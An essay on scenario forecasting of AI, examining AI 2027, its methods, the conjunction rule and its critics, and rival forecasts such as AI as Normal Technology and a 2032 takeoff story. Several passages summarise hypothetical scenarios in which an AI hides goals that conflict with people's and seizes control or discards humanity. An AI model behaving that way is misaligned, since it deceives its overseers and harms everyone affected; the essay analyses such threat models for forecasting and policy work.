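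Players in wargames think of some things the scenario writers have not. In one game, players had their AI systems design a lie detector that worked, which Kokotajlo says the team had not been thinking about before. The American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's governments every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to agree on. The president also used the lie detector to test people's loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

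Little of that reached the published slowdown ending. A box on verification lists lie detectors as one of four ways to check a treaty, with a remark that politicians would not want them. The eventual treaty depends on special chips instead. Chips may be the more plausible choice, but the change also shows how a surprising idea can end up with a smaller role when writers judge each event separately.

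*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast because some unlikely event would have caused a delay. That warning is fair, but surprises can also speed things up, so leaving them out makes a scenario too orderly but doesn't always make its date too early.

For the main questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, the team tried to choose the most likely answer. For details with many possible versions, it had to pick one even when every option was improbable. Things like power and resources are useful for almost any goal, and the story's AI comes to value them for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving that goal a 10% or 20% chance. Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election in the story because he was the team's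 best guess, although Kokotajlo says they were not confident that Vance would even run. In an early draft, a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law. When that did not happen, the team wrote a story with no meaningful regulation.

The team was not sure even of the extinction in the race ending. Lifland now puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and recalls that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the ending. The team did not carefully estimate the two years between superintelligence and the killing either.

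Writers can check which of these guesses the rest of the plot depends on by replacing each one with the next most likely version and seeing what else has to change. Replacing Vance with another candidate would alter a few paragraphs. Giving the AI a goal it could satisfy without taking power might remove the whole race ending, so that guess needs a stated probability and, ideally, an alternative branch. Percentages are awkward in a story, and the team put many of its caveats in footnotes and boxes instead.

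### What writing in order reveals

A forecaster who writes only "the United States and China agree to pause" can skip the question of how either country would know that the other had stopped. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the group ran into this problem while writing its next scenario. It wanted the two governments to agree on a pause before anyone had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. The group added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and also changed its real-world policy priorities.

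Writing events in order also makes quantities easier to compare. In the slowdown ending, American factories build about a million cars a month, and converting a tenth of the factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. Forecasts in the story then put robot production at a million a month by the middle of 2028, only a few months later. Either the robot makers take over capacity equal to the whole car industry, or each converted factory makes ten times as many robots as it made cars. The second is conceivable, since a robot can be much smaller than a car, but the two would affect jobs, politics and the supply of parts very differently.

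The AI Futures Project suggests asking at each stage whether anyone in the story could do better by acting differently. In an unpublished scenario he wrote at OpenAI, for example, Kokotajlo found that once one company pulls ahead, its rivals have a reason to demand safety rules they might have opposed while they were winning. One reader objected that real leaders often act on pride or impulse, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. Under the group's rule, characters can act this way, but the writer should give a reason when they act against their own interests.

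A story also shows where a choice could change what happens next. In AI 2027 the clearest example is the vote by a committee of a dozen frightened people on whether to keep using Agent-4. Forecasts that follow trends in computing power and benchmark scores are of little help in predicting such a vote. AI 2027 calls April 2027 the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction, because after that governments will consider extreme measures.

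### The trouble with the good ending

The team wrote the race ending first and thought it was more likely than the slowdown ending. It added the slowdown ending to work out what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it. Lifland also worried that a single ending would make the team seem more certain than it was.

The second ending was harder to write. The team tried for some time to find a version in which humanity would survive even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Lifland says they struggled to write a realistic one, because a longer pause required governments to do things the team could not make believable. The published ending therefore has a short pause that turns out to be long enough to solve alignment. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it makes optimistic technical assumptions and that they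 do not recommend it as a plan.

The difficulty of finding a good ending is weak evidence that the world has little chance of a good outcome. A few writers can search only a small number of the possible paths, and they judge each one by the same beliefs that produced the first ending. They had also started from a bad position, with a misaligned AI already at work and China a few months behind, so failing to find a good route from there is little evidence about routes that begin two years earlier.

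Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that no reliable route to safety exists from that position. If the writers would fail 90% of the time when no route exists and 60% of the time when one does, their failure should raise that person's estimate only from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the update is small whenever good writers would often fail even if a route existed.

The attempt was more useful for showing the team that a safe outcome might need more time than a company's lead provides, and that gaining more time would require an agreement between governments.

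### The tradition behind it

Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at RAND and later founded the Hudson Institute, made scenario writing a standard tool of policy analysis. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, calls the 1967 book Kahn wrote with Anthony Wiener one of the most famous products of professional futurism. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. He thought writing one forces an analyst to deal with details that abstract discussion avoids, and that scenarios can serve as artificial case histories when there are too few real ones. Both reasons apply to superintelligence, for which there are no real case histories.

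Kahn valued plausibility but warned against considering only the most probable events, because history often takes a course that observers would have found implausible. He answered critics that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device". AI 2027 uses his technique, but that defence is not available to it because its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Others can therefore score its forecasts, and the team is accountable for wrong dates.

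Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Before the crisis of 1973, his team's scenarios prepared managers for a possible sharp rise in oil prices. Wack wanted managers to change how they understood their business, which a single forecast rarely achieved. He separated developments that were already certain from those that were still open. In AI, the completion of data centres already under construction is close to certain, while a government's reaction to a stolen model is still open.

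Neither approach settled whether scenarios should have probabilities. Climate researchers debated this in 2001, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions without saying how likely each one was. In May the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* that people deciding what to do about warming first need an assessment of how likely it is. Two months later, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

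The case for Schneider's side is that people who are given no probabilities will supply their own, often by accident. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five futures but does not assess how likely each one is. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two and takes off in one. A reader who treats the five futures as equally likely gives takeoff a 20% chance, while a reader with the same evidence about AI who treats the three rates of progress as equally likely gives it 33%.

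On the other side, future emissions depend on choices that people have not made yet and may make differently after reading the scenarios. There is also no long record of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency, so an opinion stated as a percentage can look like a measurement. AI forecasts have both problems. One way to reduce them is to give probabilities for what the technology will do under a stated policy, and to treat the choice of policy as something readers can influence. The AI Futures Project does roughly this when it makes its dates conditional on no deliberate slowdown. Scenario writers should also assign the probability to a broad class of stories, such as those in which AI research is automated before governments intervene, because any complete story is almost certain to be wrong in some detail.

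### One forecast, several contrasts or a plan

AI 2027 forecasts a single dated sequence of events that branches near the end. Because it commits to a specific forecast, later events can show that it was wrong. Its weakness is that a planner can learn little from one path about all the others, and Kokotajlo hoped that other people would write alternatives. A contest for these attracted only about 15 entries, most of which he thought were poor. He marked one down as implausible because it had a speech by the Pope lead to global governance.

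Some writers produce a set of contrasting scenarios to cover a wider range of futures. For its first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Researchers removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps the method but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. Its scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can test how a policy would perform in each. The think tank Centre for Future Generations also chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly for their diversity. They range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

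A set of contrasting scenarios is useful for testing a policy but hard to prove wrong. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each of its five scenarios, so almost any outcome would be compatible with the set. Only one of the five includes a takeoff, but they were chosen for contrast, so that proportion is not an estimate of how likely a takeoff is.

A writer who recommends a path starts from a desired outcome and works out how people might reach it. In Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, Kahn called this the normative approach and distinguished it from extrapolation. The AI Futures Project published such a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments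 act together to delay it until 2040. The later date is therefore the result of a policy the writers want, while 2030 is when they have superintelligence arrive without intervention.

Much of the plan concerns verification, the step the group had found missing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that the two governments trace AI chips through their power use and sales records, then move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

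The missing 1.5% of chips could matter more than their share suggests. In AI 2027, a hidden cluster with 5% of the previous computing power does research about 5% as fast. By that rule, a secret project with all the missing chips would run at 1.5% of the old speed. With the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65 for experiment computing power, and nothing else changed, it would run at about 6.5% of the old speed, more than four times the first estimate. The project would still be slow, but it would have a long time to work during a ten-year delay.

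A plan like this can fail even if each technical step would work. A reader commenting on the announcement argued that the plan assumes political leaders will by 2028 have accepted the AI safety movement's view of a race with China, and that it leaves out the possibility that the American government takes over the AI companies. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that politicians would find much of it persuasive. The group says only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. If governments ignore it and superintelligence arrives in 2030, that would be a reason to think the group had misjudged what was politically possible, but it would not refute the plan.

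### Preparing for a scenario

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan thoroughly for AGI scenarios even if officials think them unlikely, as they would for an attack on Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001. They suggest concentrating on plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and that governments have done too little to prepare for. On this view, an official doesn't have to believe AI 2027 to ask what the government would do if a company reported that China had stolen its best model.

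This advice works best for cheap preparations. Suppose a contingency plan costs $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the scenario happened. The plan is worth having if the chance of the scenario is above 0.5%, so officials who put that chance at 5% and 50% can agree on it. If the plan costs $2 billion, the threshold is 20%, and the same officials will disagree. Schneider's demand for probabilities therefore matters more as preparations become more expensive.

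Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Redwood Research has already found that AI can often do very large software tasks when the results are easy to check, so some officials could say that the first event has happened while others point to ordinary projects on which agents still fail. To be usable, the first trigger has to specify the kind of project, the success rate and who will judge the result.

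## Testing whether a detailed story is plausible

Nobody expects every detail of AI 2027 to come true, not even its authors, so finding one that fails shows little about whether the main claims are right. The details also make the story more convincing, even though each one lowers the chance that the whole story will happen.

### The chance of a whole story

By the conjunction rule, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. A writer who adds a detail to a story therefore lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, or at best leaves it unchanged. For a story with *n* steps, the chance is

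P(story) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 11% chance. At 95% per step it has a 60% chance. A writer who is slightly too confident about every step will be far too confident about the whole.

People often multiply the chance of each step taken alone, instead of its chance given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each of ten steps has a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step then has an 80% chance overall. Multiplying those ten chances gives 11%, but the chance that all ten steps happen is 31%. Early successes are evidence that progress is fast, so once nine steps have happened, the tenth has a 94% chance.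 Correlation can also lower the total. For example, if the theft of an AI model would make companies tighten their security, one theft makes a second less likely.

The ending of a story is usually more likely than the exact story, because other events can lead to it. In AI 2027, China catches up by stealing Agent-2. If the theft had failed, a leaked algorithm or a strong American rival might have put OpenBrain under the same pressure. Suppose each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening and, whenever one fails, another event has a 50% chance of having the same effect. The chance of getting past each stage is then 90%, so the ending has a 35% chance, while the exact story has an 11% chance.

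### Why detail convinces people

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break the conjunction rule. Their best-known example was Linda, an invented woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. In one test, 85% of students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

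Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. The invasion probably seemed to give a reason for a suspension that was otherwise hard to explain.

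People make this mistake less often when a question asks for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When they asked for the number of men out of 100, only 25% did. A reader can apply this to a scenario by imagining a hundred futures and counting how many contain the event.

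Imagining or explaining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group then rated the chances of the candidate it had imagined winning higher than the other group did (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (Ross, Lepper and colleagues, 1977), participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. They then rated that event as more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

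Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues described an invented illness to students. Imagining the illness made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver. This could bias people who compare AI scenarios, because a robot factory is easier to picture than ten years of companies slowly rewriting their procedures.

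Tversky and Koehler (1994) gave a general account of these effects in *Support Theory*. People judge descriptions of events, and each description gets some amount of support, *s*, from the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

P(*A* rather than *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Splitting *A* into specific cases usually increases its total support, because each case reminds people of something they had overlooked. Suppose "AI takes over" has a support of 1 and "AI does not take over" has 4, which gives a takeover a probability of 20%. A writer then describes three kinds of takeover: by biological weapon, by robot army and by gradual loss of control. If each has a support of 0.6, their total is 1.8, and the probability rises to 31% without any new information about AI.

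In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated a 58% chance that a random death had a natural cause. Other people estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The higher figure was closer to the truth, since more than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes. Detail can correct an estimate that was too low as well as inflate one that was right, so readers who change their minds after reading AI 2027 are not necessarily making a mistake.

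Reading several scenarios does not remove the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, they found so many outcomes more plausible that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was stronger in experts who readily considered several points of view, even though they were usually the better forecasters.

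Still, considering alternatives is useful. Hirt and Markman (1995) found in *Multiple Explanation* that people who explained how a different result might come about were less biased towards the first one they had explained. A reader can combine the two findings by considering rival stories and then making their probabilities add up to 100%. If the reader gives 40% to a takeoff before 2030, 50% to one in the 2030s and 60% to a later takeoff or none, the total is 150%. Dividing each number by 1.5 gives 27%, 33% and 40%, which are consistent but not necessarily right.

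### Experiments on dates and personal stories

An early date by itself has little effect on readers' views. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. ScienceBlog reports that groups read forecasts of human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no date. People acknowledged that automation might come a little sooner, but most did not change their views on when it would affect them or what the government should do. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who read that AI breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates.

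A personal story can have more effect than an expert's. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story about living through a future event. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack against satellites. Writing a story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It also increased support for related policies, by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security.

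The choice of stories may explain part of the first result. People using the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist, while those in the comparison group read about a girl whose cancer was cured. The satellite experiment is a better comparison because both groups dealt with a cyberattack. Effects were generally larger for people who knew less about the subject. In the science experiment, policy support barely changed among those who knew more.

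None of these studies had people read a scenario like AI 2027 and then estimate the chance of superintelligence, so we don't know how much reading one would change their estimates. The older experiments suggest that the estimates would rise. Lifland told AXRP that one reason to write a scenario is that it feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument. That helps a warning reach people, but it also gives readers a reason to wait before deciding how likely the story is.

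### Marcus's case against AI 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, applied the conjunction rule to the scenario soon after it appeared. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he accepted that the future might go exactly as the story describes, but thought it vastly more likely that it would not. He compared the story's appeal to the Linda problem. To show how quickly the odds shrink, he supposed that the dark ending needed eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The chance of all eight is then about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid. He repeated the argument later that year, when the authors changed their dates.

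The calculation is correct, but its inputs make it a poor estimate. Marcus assumed for simplicity that the conditions were independent, but they are strongly related. They include reliable AI agents, new ways for AI to remember and reason, and machines with motives of their own. If AI were reliable and doing most AI research, the other technical advances would be much more likely. If each condition had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. METR's finding about Anthropic also makes one condition, AI that greatly helps AI research, much more likely than 5%.

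Marcus also treats a step that never happens and a step that happens late as the same kind of failure. He writes that the entire scenario fails if any step doesn't happen, but also that a late step would push the timeline back. Many of the steps could be late without changing the ending. If AI agents became good at research in 2029 instead of 2025, the story's dates would be wrong, but readers could still reasonably fear what came next. His argument that delays accumulate is a sound criticism of the predicted year, for the same reason that a story made of the most likely steps finishes too early.

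The ending whose probability he calculated is also very specific. In it, AI has replaced humanity with creatures bred to sit in offices and approve of everything. Learning that such creatures are unlikely would reassure almost nobody who worries about AI, because people could still lose control in other ways.

Marcus's objections to particular steps are more useful than the multiplication. He says the scenario never explains how each AI system leads to the next. In the story, Agent-2 improves by training on data that other copies produce. Marcus raises the problem described earlier, that nobody knows how to check such data outside fields like mathematics and code, for example data on how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. If he is right, AI might automate coding and then fail to become better than people at everything else, and changing the date would not make the ending plausible.

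He also noticed a storytelling device that readers can look out for. Where the plot depends on Agent-3 being a great advance, the story describes the president and his advisers reacting to a briefing about it, which makes the advance feel real without giving a technical reason to expect it. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* makes a related criticism, that the website presents speculative fiction as rigorous analysis.

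### Every detailed future is unlikely

The usual reply to Marcus is that multiplying probabilities as he does would make any story this detailed look unlikely, even one in which nothing remarkable happens. Suppose someone writes an uneventful history of the next three years with 40 details, such as which company leads in each quarter and who wins each election. If each detail has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the whole history has about a 1 in 7,500 chance. The real future will also be a detailed sequence of events that nobody would have thought likely beforehand. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote on the opening page that being concrete meant describing only one of many possible futures.

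*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) reproduces the instructions from a workshop that Kokotajlo and Lifland held when work on AI 2027 began. Participants had two hours to write a scenario that seemed to them at least as likely as any other story with similar detail. To test it, they were to imagine a critic who complained of too many unjustified assumptions, then challenge that critic to name a change that would make the story more plausible without simply removing content. The writer had succeeded if the critic couldn't name one.

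This is a fair reply to someone who says only that the story is improbable. But a story can pass the workshop's test and still have an unlikely ending. For example, there might be 10 detailed stories with a fast takeoff, each with a 1% chance, and 300 without one, each with a 0.3% chance. Every fast story is more than three times as likely as any slow one, so a writer following the rule would choose a fast story, even though there is a 90% chance that no fast takeoff happens.

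Slow futures may well be more varied than this kind of story, because a technology can fall short in many ways. A reader therefore has to estimate the probability of the broad claim separately. Marcus was right to ask for probabilities for the main steps, though his own 5% was not a serious attempt to estimate them.

### A test for scenarios

The first step is to identify the conclusion being tested and the claims it depends on. A reader can find those claims by changing each one and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Details that don't affect the conclusion can be set aside for this test. Which claims matter depends on the conclusion chosen. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 matters a great deal to a conclusion about Chinese espionage, but much less to the claim that automated research leads quickly to superintelligence.

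The next step is to estimate the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true and allowing for other events that would have the same effect. These estimates will be rough. Their main use is to show which claims two people disagree about, which a single probability for the ending cannot do.

The next step is to write or find a rival story that is just as detailed. This is fairer than comparing the original with "something else will happen", which is always more likely and requires no explanation of how. Some critics have written such rivals. Lunt thought the scenario was far off and published his own predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quoting Alexander's hope that people who disagreed would write their own version. *Slopworld 2035* describes a future in which companies replace skilled staff with mediocre AI, beginning with an architecture firm that sacks 99% of its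 architects. It calls this future very unlikely, but clearly more plausible in some respects than the typical doomsday story.

Last, the reader can look for the earliest point at which the two stories differ and ask what people would observe there. An observation helps to choose between the stories only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. If it is 90% likely under both, it doesn't help. If it is 60% likely under the first and 15% likely under the second, someone who started with even odds should move to 80% for the first after seeing it.

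### AI 2027 under the test

For example, a scenario might conclude that a misaligned AI gains control of the world after a company automates coding by the end of 2028. That conclusion depends on five claims. The table gives invented estimates, for two hypothetical readers, of the probability that each claim is true if the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Reader who finds the story plausible | Sceptical reader |
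|---|---|---|
| A company automates coding by the end of 2028 | 70% | 30% |
| Superintelligence follows within three years | 60% | 10% |
| The AI has goals that conflict with people's, and hides them | 50% | 20% |
| Nobody stops it or slows it down enough | 70% | 50% |
| It can take control and does | 80% | 30% |
| **All five** | **12%** | **0.09%** |

The first reader's total is about 130 times the second's. They disagree most about takeoff, that is, whether superintelligence follows automated coding, where the first reader's estimate is six times the second's. They differ by a factor of only 1.4 on whether governments would intervene, so they would learn more from arguing about takeoff. But even if the second reader accepted the first's estimate for takeoff, the second's total would rise to only 0.5%, still far below the first's.

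The table leaves out Vice President Vance's election, the biological weapon and the AI's exact goals. Including them would lower both totals without clarifying the readers' disagreement. The table also leaves out takeovers that begin with automated coding after 2028, so the first reader's overall estimate of an AI takeover should be higher than 12%.

Some entries can draw on earlier work. In Lifland's model from the end of 2025, 43% of runs went from automated coding to superintelligence in less than three years, a figure between the two readers' estimates. The last three claims have no similar source, because the supplement on the AI's goals only listed hypotheses.

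### AI as Normal Technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known alternative to AI 2027, came out in the same month. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society as electricity did, with the largest effects taking decades. They do not expect AI progress to stop. They write in their newsletter of the same name that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's view of their thesis much.

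Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between an invention and its effects, each with its own speed limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their paper, Narayanan gives examples. Researchers develop a method (large language models), companies turn it into a product (an AI code editor), early users try it out (people making simple apps), and society eventually adapts to it. The last stage may need new laws or reorganised institutions, which a better model can't supply. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though keeping it has obvious drawbacks.

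Narayanan and Kapoor have declined to write a scenario. When members of the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045 and considered the lack of concrete scenarios a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that forecasting by scenario makes sense only within the other side's worldview, because people and institutions can still choose radically different futures.

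This makes a fair comparison harder. A general framework is more probable than a detailed story because it makes fewer specific claims, but it is also harder to picture, so readers may underrate it. Comparing the two at equal detail requires writing the missing story. A sketch might begin as follows.

In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human, just as in AI 2027. By June, OpenBrain's researchers have more experiments ready than they have the computing power to run. The next model, in September, is excellent at problems whose answers can be checked but no better than the last one at managing a hospital's bookings. OpenBrain therefore offers forty hospitals a discount in return for their data. A year later, lawyers for thirty of them are still negotiating who will pay when the AI makes a mistake.

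The forty hospitals in the sketch are as improbable as any detail in AI 2027, but the sketch makes it easier to see where the two stories differ. Coding is automated in both. AI research then speeds up dramatically in AI 2027, while in the sketch it has to wait for experiments and for data from the outside world.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw separate conclusions about the economy and safety. Their economic conclusion depends on slow adoption, while their safety conclusion depends mainly on people being able to control AI even if it doesn't share their goals, which they think is possible without a scientific breakthrough. They point out that someone can accept one conclusion and reject the other, so a reader shouldn't multiply the probabilities of the two as if they were steps in one story.

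The two conclusions are still related, because if AI research produced an AI much better than people at everything, both slow adoption and easy control would become less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this kind of correlation, writing that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale rather than slightly.

The two sides differ on what their main disagreement is. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies it as self-improvement. The project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting models to be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss self-improvement, because they think the most important bottlenecks lie outside the AI system and can't be removed by better technical design. They do admit that if AI achieved self-improvement, their thesis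 would be more likely to be wrong.

Members of both teams have looked for an earlier test. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop that tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. Lifland, Larsen and colleagues from both teams then wrote down what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but would not be very surprised if AI in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. They thought "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do virtually everything people can, would probably not arrive before 2029, although the AI 2027 team considered this only barely more likely than not.

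A record benchmark score or a botched flight booking is therefore not much evidence for one side over the other. Both teams also predicted that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. That prediction now looks too cautious, and if mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is evidence against both teams.

Both teams agree in their joint statement that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so", because something else will become the bottleneck. They don't say how large a speedup would be dramatic. In AI 2027, AI has already tripled the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027, before any system can replace the company's coders. Either the AI 2027 authors don't consider a tripling dramatic or their view has changed since the scenario. Without a number, METR's estimate that progress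 at Anthropic has doubled is compatible with the joint statement, and both teams can say they expected it.

A clearer test would come if a company automated nearly all of its AI research. AI 2027 predicts that progress should then accelerate sharply within months, including at tasks with no checkable answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that progress should remain uneven and that the company should still depend on users and customers for feedback. They also predict, regardless of whether research is fully automated, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction would be fairly easy to check in a tournament with experienced teams.

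Both sides also agree in their joint essay that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. No equally simple result would refute the AI 2027 forecasts, because their probability distributions have long tails. But a decade without strong AGI would count heavily against them, since they put the chance of it arriving by then above 50%.

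### A takeoff in the 2030s

romeo, who worked on AI 2027, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* on three Sundays and published it in November 2025. It is a useful rival because it accepts many of the same ideas about takeoff but has automated coding arrive almost six years later. In the late 2020s AI companies concentrate on selling products. More users mean more money and more data to train on, and by late 2028 the four leading companies earn a combined $1 trillion a year from AI.

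In this scenario, coding takes longer to automate because companies can't find a cheap way to train AI on long, complicated work with little feedback. In early 2030 the best systems have an 80% time horizon of a month of work on an extended version of METR's old tasks, but only eight hours on a more realistic set. They speed up AI research by 40%. A superhuman coder arrives in January 2033, by which time US unemployment has reached about 10%.

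The story then splits into two branches. In one, the new coder already has the research taste of a median researcher at the company, and a month later it matches the best. It helps invent algorithms that learn from far less data, and American superintelligence arrives by the end of that summer. Its makers have tried to teach it to love people, and for a while it treats them like favourite toys, but it eventually loses interest in them. In the other branch, AI learns mainly from experience on the job, and its research taste is still poor in late 2033. China overtakes the United States by using more robots and producing more chips, and Chinese superintelligence, which its makers control, arrives in June 2035.

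| | AI 2027 | *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | AI as Normal Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on the pace of research | 50% faster in early 2026, three times as fast by January 2027 | 40% faster in early 2030 | Faster, but not dramatically |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | January 2033 | No date |
| From there to superintelligence | 9 months | About 8 months or 2.5 years | Self-improvement does not lead there |
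| Main obstacle after automated coding | Keeping control of the AI | Research taste and data, in the slower branch | Feedback from the real world and slow adoption |

The test separates the story's claims that affect its date from those that affect its ending. For example, romeo later came to think that China would take longer to build advanced chip-making machines than it does in the story. That weakens the branch in which China wins but doesn't change the date of the superhuman coder. The sudden acceleration in time horizons also matters little to the date. In October 2032 the horizon is four months and begins to double every month, reaching the story's one-year threshold in January 2033. If it had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached that threshold in the summer of 2033, leaving aside the stricter success rate that the story also requires.

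The date depends much more on the claim that AI struggles to learn long, messy work throughout the 2020s. Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google partly supports that claim, because agents there complete much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. But this story and AI 2027 first differ clearly over how much AI is already speeding up research, and the evidence on that point counts against this story. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic in late 2026, which is larger than the speed-up romeo expected in 2030. AI 2027's early figures are much closer to that estimate, though they cover only algorithms and so aren't exactly comparable.

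This favours the earlier dates but doesn't settle how fast takeoff will be, because the two stories have takeoffs of similar length if romeo's faster branch is right. Which of romeo's branches happens depends partly on how good the first automated coder is at choosing experiments. If it is as good as a median researcher, the last human researchers may have only weeks before AI surpasses them, but they might have more than a year if it is closer to the 30th percentile, as in the slower branch. METR's failure to get useful evaluation designs from public models in 2026 is a reason to take the slower branch seriously, even for someone who expects automated coding in 2027.

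## Scoring a forecast against events and revising it

Readers can start scoring a forecast of superintelligence before superintelligence arrives, because a scenario also dates earlier events, and they can check each one when its date passes. Where the scenario gives a number, such as a company's revenue, they can compare its real growth rate with the predicted one. If the forecaster also gave probabilities for near-term outcomes, readers can check whether outcomes given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

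*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a set of forecasts designed to be scored. For each of five kinds of task, including mathematics and playing games, the forecaster named something AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and something harder with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, about five of the ten events should happen. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens, and a 20% forecast scores 0.64. If all ten events happened, the average would be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and the forecaster would have been much too cautious.

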